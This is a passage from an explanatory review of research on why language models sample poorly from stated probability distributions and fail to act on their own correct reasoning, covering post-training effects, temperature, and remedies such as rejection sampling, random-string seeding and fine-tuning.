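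Some of the bias came from the wording, which gave only the probability of a 1. When the prompt gave both probabilities, the average distance over 101 different coins fell from about 0.25 to 0.12. A perfect sampler would have scored about 0.03. But the same change made DeepSeek-V3 worse, and no single wording was best for all four models in the study. Longer reasoning before the flip helped Llama slightly but did not consistently help GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen2.5. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that instructions mentioning only heads or only tails also bias people who imagine a coin flip.

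Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had already found a similar mismatch for opinions. They asked five models how groups such as Democrats or Republicans would answer survey questions, and compared three ways of getting their estimates. GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.229. When it wrote a string of 30 simulated answers, the proportions were off by 0.278. Its next-token probabilities were off by 0.550, worse than the 0.363 from assuming every option is equally popular.

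The "knowledge-to-simulation gap" is the difference between stating percentages and writing simulated answers. Across the five models, the strings of simulated answers had 9 to 44 percent more error than the stated percentages. Part of this extra error comes from the shortness of the strings, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. String length does not explain the much larger error in the next-token probabilities.

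### One answer in two hundred calls

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on seven target distributions, with 200 separate calls for each. One was the 70/30 example, in which the model answered A every time. It made no errors on the one target that required no randomness, "always output 5". On five others, which split the probability unevenly or between two extremes, it gave the same answer in at least 98 percent of calls. On an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same answer in 94 percent of calls.

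GPT-4o followed the instructions in part. One target required 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o always answered 1, so it avoided the forbidden numbers but ignored the even split. Swapping the 70/30 target so that B became the likelier answer changed all 200 answers from A to B. This counts against the strictest version of the view that describing and executing are separate, because the stated proportions do affect the model's answers, though only by indicating which answer is likeliest.

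GPT-4o also favoured certain answers when the researchers asked for a random choice without listing any probabilities. It chose 42 in 78 percent of calls for a whole number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97 percent of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85 percent of coin flips. When told not to pick 42, it never did, but it picked 37 more than half the time. People also have strong preferences, though far weaker than GPT-4o's. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites studies in which 28 percent of 1,770 people gave 7 as the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind.

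Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on a slightly different set of five targets. In eight of them, they asked for one sample per call. Some of these prompts included how lopsided the model's earlier answers had been, while others included 20 examples in the right proportions or an instruction to reason step by step. The average distance from the targets ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across the eight prompts. In the other two, they asked for a description, either as a list of 20 answers in the right proportions or as a set of probabilities from which a program drew the samples. The average distance was 0.03 for both.

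One of the eight failed prompts gave the model a textbook sampling method. For the 70/30 target, the model picks a number u between 0 and 1, then answers A if u is below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly in every call, but its values of u all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. On the even choice among five numbers, it often didn't apply the method, and its answer matched its u only 37.5 percent of the time.

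The list of 20 is better understood as a description of the distribution, written out answer by answer, than as sampling, because the model seems to build the list to fit the proportions. The answers appeared in almost the same order in ten separate lists, and the lists for a fair coin tended to alternate between heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list of only one answer, the failure returned in full.

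### Other models and other distributions

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ran the largest benchmark of this kind, with 11 models and 15 distributions, ranging from a weighted coin and the bell curve to ones that statisticians use for rare extremes. Each model had to produce 1,000 samples from each distribution, once in a single long response and once in 1,000 independent calls. A model passed if a statistical test could not distinguish its samples from the target distribution at the 1 percent level.

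In independent calls, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution, and the other, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, passed only on a coin weighted 70 to 30. In single long responses, the median model passed on 7 percent of the distributions and the best, GPT-4o, passed on 40 percent. A model writing a long list has its earlier numbers in context and can correct for them. In further tests with two of the models, however, lists of more than 1,000 numbers drifted away from the target.

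The test is strict enough that, with 1,000 flips, a coin weighted at 74 percent would fail as a 70 percent coin more often than not. But most of the failures in independent calls were large. On the 70 percent coin, six of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had errors of 0.31 or 0.32, about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) report similar results from Google DeepMind in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. Four Qwen and Gemini models drew random digits, numbers between 0 and 1, and values from a bell curve. The researchers calculated the probability that a perfect sampler would miss each target by at least as much as each model did. The highest of the twelve probabilities was about 2 in 10⁴². This shows that the errors are real, but not how large they are, because with many samples even a modest bias produces a tiny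 probability.

Their server-patrol example gives a better idea of what the bias can cost. A model guards four servers but can inspect only one per request, and an attacker who has studied its habits picks one to attack. The best policy is to inspect each server a quarter of the time, which lets 75 percent of attacks succeed. The prompt told the model to do exactly this. Over 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70 percent of the time and server D about once in a thousand calls. An attacker who always goes for the least protected server succeeds with probability

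1 − (the smallest inspection probability),

which came to 96.6 percent against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 percent against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. No one staged the attacks, so these are calculated worst cases. They assume that the attacker has seen enough inspections to know the pattern.

The same bias appears in more ordinary tasks. Zhao and colleagues had six models write medical multiple-choice questions and told them to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-4o made B the correct answer in 46.8 percent of its questions and D in 5.5 percent, so a student who always guessed B would have got nearly half right.

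Not every model collapses to one answer, though. When Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 calls for a number from 1 to 100, but GPT-5.4 chose its most common answer, 73, in only 11 percent. On a 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave the likelier answer 77 percent of the time. It still missed most of the other targets by a wide margin, although all five models could list 20 answers in nearly perfect proportions. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi-k2.5, a Chinese model, spread its choices almost evenly over the whole numbers from −10 to 10 in English but gave a single answer in Chinese. Most models in that benchmark also produced four-digit PINs that looked nearly uniform, but with 10,000 possible PINs, it takes a very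 large sample to tell whether all are equally likely or the answers are merely varied.

### Is the description only a copy?

The near-perfect descriptions of 70/30 and similar targets could simply be copied from the prompt, so Jang and colleagues used survey questions, where the model has to supply the distribution itself. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults, each with five answer options on a scale. To get samples, they had GPT-4o answer each question 100 times, each time playing a different person defined by race, sex, age, education, income and political party. To get a description, they asked it once per question what share of people chose each option. The pooled answers were off by 0.46 from the real results, and the descriptions were off by 0.22. Using the profiles of people who had actually answered each question did not reduce the error in the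 pooled answers (0.48).

This is good evidence that the descriptions are more than copies, but weaker evidence about sampling, because one request is about the public and the other is about a single person. A model might know what Americans think overall and still be poor at playing individuals, and these results can't distinguish bad role-play from bad sampling. Of 100 combinations of person and question, 57 produced the same answer in all 50 repeated calls. This is a fault only if a profile stands for everyone who fits it, since people of the same age, income and party still disagree. A single person with a firm opinion would give the same answer each time.

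Comparing a model's answers directly with the distribution it described, without using the real survey results, comes closer to measuring the gap between describing and doing. The pooled answers of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, differed from the distributions they had described by 0.51 and 0.56. The models' answers did not match their own estimates, whether or not those estimates were right, although playing a person and describing a population are still different tasks.

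Missing knowledge doesn't explain the pattern either. Across questions, the error in GPT-4o's descriptions had almost no correlation with the error in its samples. Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its descriptions were closer to the survey results (0.34) than its samples were (0.49).

These descriptions reflect real but approximate knowledge. An error of 0.22 means the description puts 22 percent of the responses under the wrong option. On a different set of questions, Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.20, only somewhat better than the 0.25 for people's guesses about the same groups.

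### How post-training narrows the choice

Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three model families to find the source of the failure. The figures are average distances over five targets.

| Model family (Jang and colleagues) | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

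A model that always gave the likeliest answer would have an average distance of 0.54 on the table's five targets, the same as the tuned Qwen model. A model that ignored the instructions and chose evenly among the options would average 0.18, slightly better than any of the base models. So we can't conclude from the base models' lower scores that they can sample from a distribution on request. On the 70/30 target, the base versions of Mistral and Qwen did better than choosing evenly would, with distances of 0.03 and 0.08. On the two uneven five-way targets, all three base models scored about as badly as choosing evenly would. It would therefore be too strong to say that post-training destroyed a working skill, though it clearly reduced the spread of the answers.

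In another exception, the tuned Llama model did better than its base model, coming within 0.02 of the 70/30 target while the base model missed by 0.15.

A further complication is that the base models saw three worked examples before each question, because they do not reliably follow bare instructions, while the tuned models saw none. Jang and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the weights. They took the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's weights, multiplied it by a factor α, and added the result to the base:

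weights = base + α × (tuned − base).

This gives the base model at α = 0, the tuned model at α = 1, and a model moved a quarter further in the same direction at α = 1.25. For Qwen2.5, the average distance rose from 0.198 to 0.459 to 0.519. For the first tuning stage of OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from 0.236 to 0.317 to 0.410. The tuned Qwen model had scored 0.540 with its normal chat prompt, so the prompt accounts for some of the difference in the table, but the weights account for most of it.

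Copies of OLMo-2 released after each training stage show performance getting worse at every step. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Each stage starts from the previous one, so the figures do not show how much harm any stage would do alone. Further training does not always cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder, made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens without instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than that base model.

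West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had already independently found an effect in the same direction. Base models did better than aligned models at random numbers and at games such as rock-paper-scissors that reward unpredictability. Ansari measured the effect without sampling, by calculating the probability that a model responds to "Give me a random integer" by writing each possible number and then stopping. Tuning made the probabilities less even in all 15 pairs of models. The most extreme case was Google's gemma-3-4b, whose distance from an even choice among 1 to 30 rose from 0.135 to 0.966. When Ansari started the tuned model's reply with "Answer: ", it gave 17 a probability of essentially 1.

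There is a plausible reason for this. Preference training and reinforcement learning usually score one response at a time, and the average score is

p(A) × score(A) + p(B) × score(B).

If A scores even slightly higher than B, this sum is largest when A has all the probability. The score doesn't reward giving B 30 percent of the time, because that frequency is a property of many responses, not of any single one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's tuned model shows the effect and its developers describe its post-training as fine-tuning on examples, without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

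Zhang attributes the describing-doing gap to text prediction, which never forces a model's explanations to guide its actions. Much of the damage to sampling, though, comes from the later stages of training. Base models can also already describe distributions. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B could list 20 answers in roughly the right proportions, with errors between 0.01 and 0.17.

### Why a higher temperature does not help

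Raising the temperature fails because the logits are too far apart. With the 70/30 target in the prompt, GPT-4o's logit for A was 14.75 higher than its logit for B. Without any target the gap was 6.5, so stating the proportions widened it.

A 70/30 split needs a gap of only about 0.85 after division by the temperature T, so the required temperature is

T = 14.75 / 0.85 ≈ 17,

while the highest setting that OpenAI's interface allows is 2. At that setting, B would still appear only about once in 1,600 answers.

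Even without the limit, no single temperature would work for every target. Jang and colleagues calculate that one of the five-way targets would need a temperature of at least 56. Temperature acts on the whole vocabulary, so raising it to 17 would make B more likely, but also many thousands of irrelevant tokens. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on models that allow them. The samples still failed the tests of fit, and the models increasingly failed to answer in the required format.

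### Missing randomness or wrong odds

Models do much better when they are given a random number. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked for a random choice from a list of seven colours. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 falls in the fifth, and answered with the fifth colour, purple. With a fresh number in each call, Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed the test of fit for random digits, and those with 8 billion or more also passed it for the bell curve. Models with at least 4 billion parameters could also work through the code of a random number generator without running it and get the right output more than 90 percent of the time, if the prompt included a seed, the starting number from which the generator calculates its output. The bias returned when the models had to choose the seed themselves.

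Gu and colleagues conclude that models fail specifically at generating random numbers. Zhao and colleagues write that current models "lack a functional internal sampler". Jang and colleagues disagree, writing that "the failure is calibration, not randomness." They point out that the software already supplies the randomness, so the error is in the odds the network gives it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, agree with Jang and colleagues and call the problem "probabilistic miscalibration", one of four ways they think a model's confidence departs from reality.

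For answers of one or two tokens, the evidence favours the explanation that the model assigns the wrong probabilities. Ansari took probabilities directly from the model, before any draw, and they were already lopsided. A common setting that discards the least likely tokens added only 0.035 to the median distance. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands on heads with a probability of 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. No temperature could correct this, because temperature never changes which token is most likely. After training that rewarded the model for producing each outcome as often as the target required, the probability fell to 0.041. That is still about eight times the target, but the improvement came from changing the weights, with no new source of randomness.

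The success with supplied numbers fits both explanations. A random number in the prompt turns sampling into a calculation with one correct answer, which suits a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer. But the result counts against the idea that models can describe sampling procedures but not carry them out, since Qwen3-32B worked out a procedure and followed it correctly.

The argument that randomness is missing is stronger when a model reasons before it answers. The reasoning may settle the choice before the model reaches the answer, so the probabilities at the answer token are a poor guide to how often the model would choose A over many calls. Random sampling affects the wording of the reasoning, but nothing ensures that this variation produces answers in the right proportions. Asking the model to write its own random text first only partly solves the problem. *Mutual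 Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such strings contain repeated patterns, which bias the samples made from them. GPT-4o's choices of u, which never went above 0.65 on the 70/30 target, failed for much the same reason.

Even here, a model could in principle produce a good random number by giving the right odds for each digit of u. But in practice no one knows how to read those odds off a model that reasons at length, and using an outside random number avoids the problem. That number must come from a truly external source, though. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to draw their samples, the programs kept returning the same values, probably because every run started from the same hidden seed. Gemini 3.0 Pro sampled correctly when prompted to take the seed from the current time, but Gemini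 2.5 sometimes left that line out of its code.

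## Methods that turn a correct description into better samples

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still produce varied answers if something in the prompt changes between calls. Most fixes for the sampling failure rely on this. If a fix works without changing the weights and requires the model to apply the distribution it described, that is evidence that the description reflects usable knowledge. If a program draws the samples instead, they may be just as good, but they provide less information about the model.

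### Judging a coin flip instead of making one

Rejection sampling is an old statistical method for drawing from a difficult distribution with the help of an easy one. A program draws a value x from the easy distribution, Q, and accepts it as a sample from the target distribution, P, with probability

A(x) = P(x) / (M · Q(x)),

where M is the largest value of P(x) / Q(x) over all outcomes. Dividing by M keeps the probability from going above 1. If the program rejects the value, it draws another.

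Xiao and colleagues adapted this method for language models and called it verbalised rejection sampling. A program flips a fair coin. The prompt describes P and Q in words, gives the result, and instructs the model to reason before answering T to accept the result or F to reject it.

Suppose the target is a coin that lands on 1 with a probability of 0.7, and the model proposes fair flips. The ratio P(x) / Q(x) is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for a 1 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for a 0, so M, the larger ratio, is 1.4. The model should accept every 1 and accept a 0 with a probability of 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. Out of 1,000 fair flips, it would keep about 500 ones and 214 zeros, so about 70 percent of the kept flips would be ones.

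Accepting a 0 with a probability of 0.43 is still a random choice, which models make badly, but a mistake now has less effect because it changes only the half of the flips that came up 0. If the model's acceptance probability is 0.10 too high, it keeps 264 zeros, and the share of ones becomes 500/764, or about 0.654. That misses the target by 0.046, whereas the same error in direct sampling would miss it by 0.10.

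Xiao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the model makes no mistakes about the value it should always accept, and that its acceptance probability for the other value, x̂, is wrong by at most c. The total variation distance from the target is then at most

Q(x̂)Mc / (1 − Q(x̂)Mc).

In the example, Q(x̂)Mc is 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the limit is 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. This is lower than c, the worst error of direct sampling, whenever c is less than 1/(Q(x̂)M) − 1. That means c must be below 0.43 for a 0.7 coin and below 0.11 for a 0.9 coin, so the guarantee is weaker for lopsided targets. If the first assumption fails and the model sometimes rejects a value it should always accept, the limit rises to Mc / (1 − Mc), which is 0.16 in the example and no better than direct sampling.

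The researchers tested four models on 101 coins, with probabilities from 0 to 1, and collected 100 accepted flips for each. The table gives the difference between the observed and target frequency of ones, summed over all coins and averaged over four wordings of the prompt. A perfect sampler would score about 3 because of chance.

| Summed error (Xiao and colleagues) | Direct sampling | Verbalised rejection sampling |
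|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.81 | 6.08 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 21.00 | 11.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.30 | 6.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 20.27 | 5.47 |

To measure how much the new wording contributed, they removed the program's coin by always proposing a 1. Llama's error was then 11.86, so the wording alone helped it, but GPT-4.1-nano's error rose to 26.68. In these runs, Llama often left M out of the formula. When the prompt explained how to calculate M, Llama calculated it correctly, but its error with the full method rose slightly, from 6.08 to 7.36. The improvement in the samples therefore did not come from the model understanding rejection sampling better.

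The program's coin probably explains much of the gain. In one published log, Llama correctly calculated an acceptance probability of 0.33, noted that it had no random number generator, and rejected the proposed 0 because 0.33 is less than 0.5. A model that followed this rule every time would make no random choices. Any target between one third and two thirds would come out as 50/50, and any more lopsided target would always give the likelier value. Yet its summed error would be about 14, well below Llama's 19.81 for direct sampling. Llama actually scored 6.08, so its decisions must have varied in a useful way, but the coin and a fixed rule would have produced a good part of the improvement.

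The method also helps less as the number of outcomes grows. It cut Llama's error by 61 percent for a single flip, on a smaller set of coins, and by 33 percent for the number of ones in five flips.

### Drawing from the model's own description

A simpler approach is to ask the model for the distribution and let a program draw from it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to open-ended requests, where nobody has listed the possible answers in advance. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. A program then picks one of the five, either according to those probabilities or with equal chances.

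Their explanation begins with the people who rate answers for preference training. If raters favour familiar text even when two answers are equally good, training will sharpen the base model's preferences. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities become proportional to

(base model's probability)^γ, with γ greater than 1.

With γ = 2, a 70/30 split becomes 84/16, and with γ = 5 it becomes about 99/1. In 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct, the raters tended to rate as more helpful the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. A request for one joke therefore produces the most typical joke. But the most typical response to a request for a distribution is itself a distribution, which can contain the variety the model learned from text.

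The best evidence for this comes from tests with US states. Models asked to name one kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. But the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated for all fifty, averaged over ten attempts, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. In a test on poems, a 70-billion-parameter model after preference training retained 23.8 percent of its base model's diversity when asked directly and 66.8 percent with Verbalized Sampling.

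It is less clear that asking for probabilities improves much on asking for a list alone. On a scale from 1 to 4, human judges rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems, adding probabilities made more difference than asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list with probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possible answers when asked for a plain list and 87 percent when also asked for probabilities, although a small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

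For survey questions, the probabilities themselves are the result researchers want. Jang and colleagues roughly halved the error of pooled individual answers by asking the model for a description instead, and they found no significant difference between this method and Verbalized Sampling. Both methods can only be as accurate as the model's knowledge of the population. They also don't produce an answer from each simulated person, which some simulations need because later events depend on those answers.

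### Changing the wording between calls

For those simulations, Jang and colleagues kept one call per person but varied the prompt. A program randomly chose one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the description of the person. Across the 100 Pew questions, GPT-4o's distance from the real results fell from 0.46 to 0.36, or 21 percent.

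Almost any added variety would improve on a model that keeps repeating itself, so the researchers checked whether the new answers were more than noise. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases had no effect. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also became more like the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. In two small open models, the distance between the pooled answers and the distribution the model had described fell from 0.51 to 0.29 and from 0.56 to 0.38. Both models' pooled answers ended up closer to that distribution than to an even split.

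This suggests that some of the knowledge in the description also affects individual answers once the prompt stops favouring the same option every time. Shuffling the options can cancel a preference for the first one, but varying the prompt gives the model no way to produce a particular proportion, such as choosing A seven times in ten. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tried a similar remedy on DeepSeek-R1, using 50 paraphrases and random option orders. It worked well when all the options were supposed to be equally likely and worse when one was supposed to be more likely.

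### Random strings written by the model

Misaki and Akiba's own method runs entirely inside the model. They prompt the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer, without specifying how. DeepSeek-R1 usually added up the numeric codes of the characters and took the remainder after division, or used a more elaborate formula of the same kind. For a 70/30 target, the model could divide the sum by 10 and answer A for remainders from 0 to 6 and B for 7 to 9. The codes for "k7Qz" add up to 365, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the answer would be A.

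The randomness comes from the software, which samples each token as the model writes the string. Individual characters can be biased, because the errors shrink as the string gets longer. For example, if each character's code is even 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the sum of ten codes is even 50.3 percent of the time. Misaki and Akiba prove more generally that the error from the string shrinks towards zero as long as most of the characters are not too heavily biased.

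They tested five models with a coin that should land on tails 70 percent of the time, and measured error with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. GPT-4o always answered tails without a string, scoring 0.117, and improved to 0.010 with one. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.070 to 0.0015, about as good as a random number generator, which scored 0.0019 over the same number of flips. The method also helped DeepSeek-R1 break even at rock-paper-scissors against programs built to exploit patterns.

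GPT-4o failed when Jang and colleagues asked it to pick a random number directly, because it chose only mid-range values. The remainder of a long sum is harder to bias towards particular values, because the remainder depends on every character.

The weak point is the assumption that the characters vary independently. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began strings with "K7mP9xQ2", and that Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. If a model writes the same string each time, any calculation on that string will give the same result each time.

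The proposed remedy is to have the model write two strings of 16 characters, shuffle each one, and compare them position by position. It writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. If both characters come from the same distribution, however lopsided, each is equally likely to be the higher one, so

P(1) = (1 − γ) / 2,

where γ now stands for the chance that the two characters are the same. With ten equally common characters, γ is 0.1 and the probability of a 1 is 0.45. The model reads the 16 digits as a binary number, divides by 2¹⁶ to get a value between 0 and 1, and converts that value into a sample from the target.

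The method's samples matched the target more closely than those from direct requests or a single string in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution, as measured by the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the samples and the target. The method also spread the correct answers to multiple-choice questions more evenly across the letters. Qwen3.5-9B made C the correct answer 64 percent of the time and A only 3 percent without the method, but with two strings it used each letter 24 to 26 percent of the time.

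Checks on each stage showed where the remaining error came from. In 20 of the 25 combinations, the error was almost the same right after the comparison of the strings as it was at the end, so the later arithmetic added little. Replacing the model's strings with ones from a program reduced the error further. For Claude Opus 4.6 on an even spread from 0 to 1, the largest gap was 0.34 with the original strings, 0.14 after shuffling and 0.06 with the program's strings. (All three figures use a program for the later steps.)

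The same checks show that a model can produce fairly good samples without carrying out the procedure it was told to follow, so its samples don't show whether it followed the procedure. MiniMax-M2.5 compared the strings correctly in no more than 24 percent of attempts, yet its arithmetic mistakes often left the overall distribution nearly unchanged.

### Training a model to give the right odds

Fine-tuning can correct a model's probabilities directly, so that ordinary sampling gives the right proportions. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, 2026) trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to produce random numbers from 24 kinds of distribution, then tested them on 12 other kinds. They trained only a small set of added weights.

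In one version, the model learns the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose it should answer 10, 12 or 25 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The first digit should then be 1 half the time, and after a 1, the next digit should be 0 with a probability of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 2 with a probability of 0.6. In the other version, the model trains on individual answers drawn from the target. This version needs no table of probabilities but used about ten times as many updates. With the same number of updates, the two versions performed about equally well.

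On the new kinds of distribution, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. Even the worst of four new wordings gave better results than the best wording had given before training. The models also gave more varied answers to requests that weren't in the training data, such as naming a random city. Training on numbers can't have taught the models any new cities, so they must already have known cities that they almost never named. This test measured only variety, because no one had specified how often each city should appear. The main drawback was that some models got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

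In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on real survey answers. They compared how often two independent answers to the same question matched for the models and for people. If people split 70/30 between two answers, the probability of a match is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while for a model that always gives the same answer it is 1. Before this training, three of the four models had typical match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. With enough data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people, and the same training made them less varied.

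The measure doesn't show whether the model favours the right answer, because a 30/70 split also scores 0.58. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model close enough to the target distribution must have nearly the right amount of variety, but a model with the right amount of variety can still be far from the target. The result also doesn't show that the models had already learned the human distribution, since the training data supplied it. It does show that post-training need not narrow a model's answers, because ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples can widen them.

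### What the repairs reveal about the gap

| Method | Source of the randomness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised rejection sampling | A program's fair coin, plus the model's decisions | Up to two calls per sample on average, each with written reasoning |
| Verbalized Sampling | A program that draws from the model's list | Several candidates for each answer used; quality drops if the list is too long |
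| Varied prompts | A program that picks the wording and order | No extra calls |
| One random string | The draws of the model's own tokens | Longer answers; models below about 8 billion parameters may fail |
| Two random strings | The draws of the model's own tokens | Still longer answers and more arithmetic |
| Calling code | A random number generator | Access to tools, and a target that a program can represent |
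| Fine-tuning | The ordinary draw, with corrected odds | Training, and sometimes weaker performance elsewhere |

The single-string method gives the best evidence that the knowledge was intact. GPT-4o's weights stayed the same and it received no outside random number, yet it turned the stated proportions into a calculation and usually chose accordingly. The two-string method gives weaker evidence because the prompt supplies most of the procedure.

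Verbalized Sampling moves the random draw outside the model. The US states result shows that the model had real knowledge of a distribution, but not that it could use that knowledge when giving a single answer. Calling code moves more of the work outside, because the model describes a procedure and a computer carries it out, as with the Tower of Hanoi program. Verbalised rejection sampling falls in between, since the program's coin flips provide much of the variety and the model adjusts the proportions.

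A model that has to call a random number generator may still understand probability, just as people may understand it perfectly well but use coins and dice because they are bad at inventing random numbers. The paper on the two-string method is too harsh when it argues that such a model "has merely memorized the vocabulary of probability" and still lacks functional competence. Calling code is usually the best choice when the outcomes and their probabilities are known. It helps less with a request for a random city or a new story, where the model has to supply the possibilities as well as choose among them.

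GPT-4o sampled better with random strings even though they also add steps to the task, which is further evidence that accumulating small errors did not cause its failure.

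## Acting on conclusions the model has already stated

In many decisions one action is best, and a model can write down everything that identifies it and then choose another. This is usually called the knowing-doing gap, a name that comes from *BALROG* (Paglieri et al., 2024), a benchmark that tests models on six games. In one of them, the dungeon-exploration game NetHack, models ate rotten food and took the stairs up from the first level, even though they correctly said when asked that rotten food is dangerous and that taking those stairs ends the game.

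The questions and the game were separate, so a model might have had the facts but failed to recall them during the game, like Ryle's chess player who doesn't think of the right maxim. In a stricter test, the model writes out what it knows immediately before it acts.

### Choosing between buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with Gemma2 27B, an open Google model from 2024. They used a multi-armed bandit, a task named after slot machines. The model chooses among several coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. The model isn't told the averages and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. If it keeps pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far, it may never find a better one.

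The upper-confidence-bound rule handles this by giving each button a score,

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln(t) / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The player presses the button with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the button.

Suppose a player has pressed red eight times, for an average of 1.0, and blue twice, for an average of 0.6. Red scores 1.0 + √(4.61/8) ≈ 1.76, and blue scores 0.6 + √(4.61/2) ≈ 2.12. The rule picks blue, although red has the higher average, because two presses give little information about blue. If the player has never pressed a third button, green, its n is zero and its score counts as infinite, so the rule picks green first.

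The researchers told the model to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if its calculation gave the highest score to the right button. They allowed errors in the scores themselves because the model was poor at logarithms and square roots. They called a choice optimal if it had the highest score of all the buttons, and greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons already pressed.

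Over 64 games, 87 percent of the model's reasoning was correct. Even when it was, Schmied and colleagues report that the model made the greedy choice 58 percent of the time and the optimal choice 21 percent. (Their introduction puts the greedy share at 64 percent, but on either figure greedy choices are far more common than optimal ones.)

### Where the reasoning went wrong

These definitions make the result narrower than it sounds, because every greedy choice was a failure to try a new button. Once the player has pressed every button, the best of the pressed buttons is the best of all, so choosing it counts as optimal. Recognising that an untried button comes first requires only noticing a count of zero, with no arithmetic. A model that never tries the last button also repeats the error on each remaining press, so the same habit can be counted many times.

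In the one full response that the researchers published, the error occurred within the written reasoning, between the calculation and the conclusion. The model gave the untried buttons infinite scores and noted that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green, which it had already pressed seven times, had the highest score, and pressed green. Its action matched its final written conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted the scores just above it.

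Smaller models may fail earlier, at the calculation itself. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three buttons. The model mainly struggled to identify the best button, which it did in only 13.7 percent of steps. It also had trouble acting on its correct answers, choosing the best button in 41.6 percent of those steps, when picking at random would succeed a third of the time.

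### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma2 with reinforcement learning. The models wrote their own reasoning, chose a button and learned from the reward. After training, both played better, and the smaller one tried 12 percent more of the buttons. Giving the smaller model an extra point for each new button during training raised the share it tried from about 50 to 70 percent.

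The researchers conclude that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap. But they measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train this way, so they showed only that the training increases exploration. That increase is still relevant because a lack of exploration caused all the greedy errors. *PaperGuide* offers a more direct comparison, though with a model trained to read scientific papers. PaperGuide-7B acted on its correct reasoning 50.3 percent of the time, a modest gain over 41.6 percent.

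When the researchers made the 27-billion-parameter model try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the upper-confidence-bound rule. The model could use evidence well but had not been gathering enough of it. The researchers also fine-tuned the smallest model on choices made by the rule. It then played about as well as the rule whether or not the training examples included the calculations, so it did not need to be able to write out the reasons for its choices to play well.

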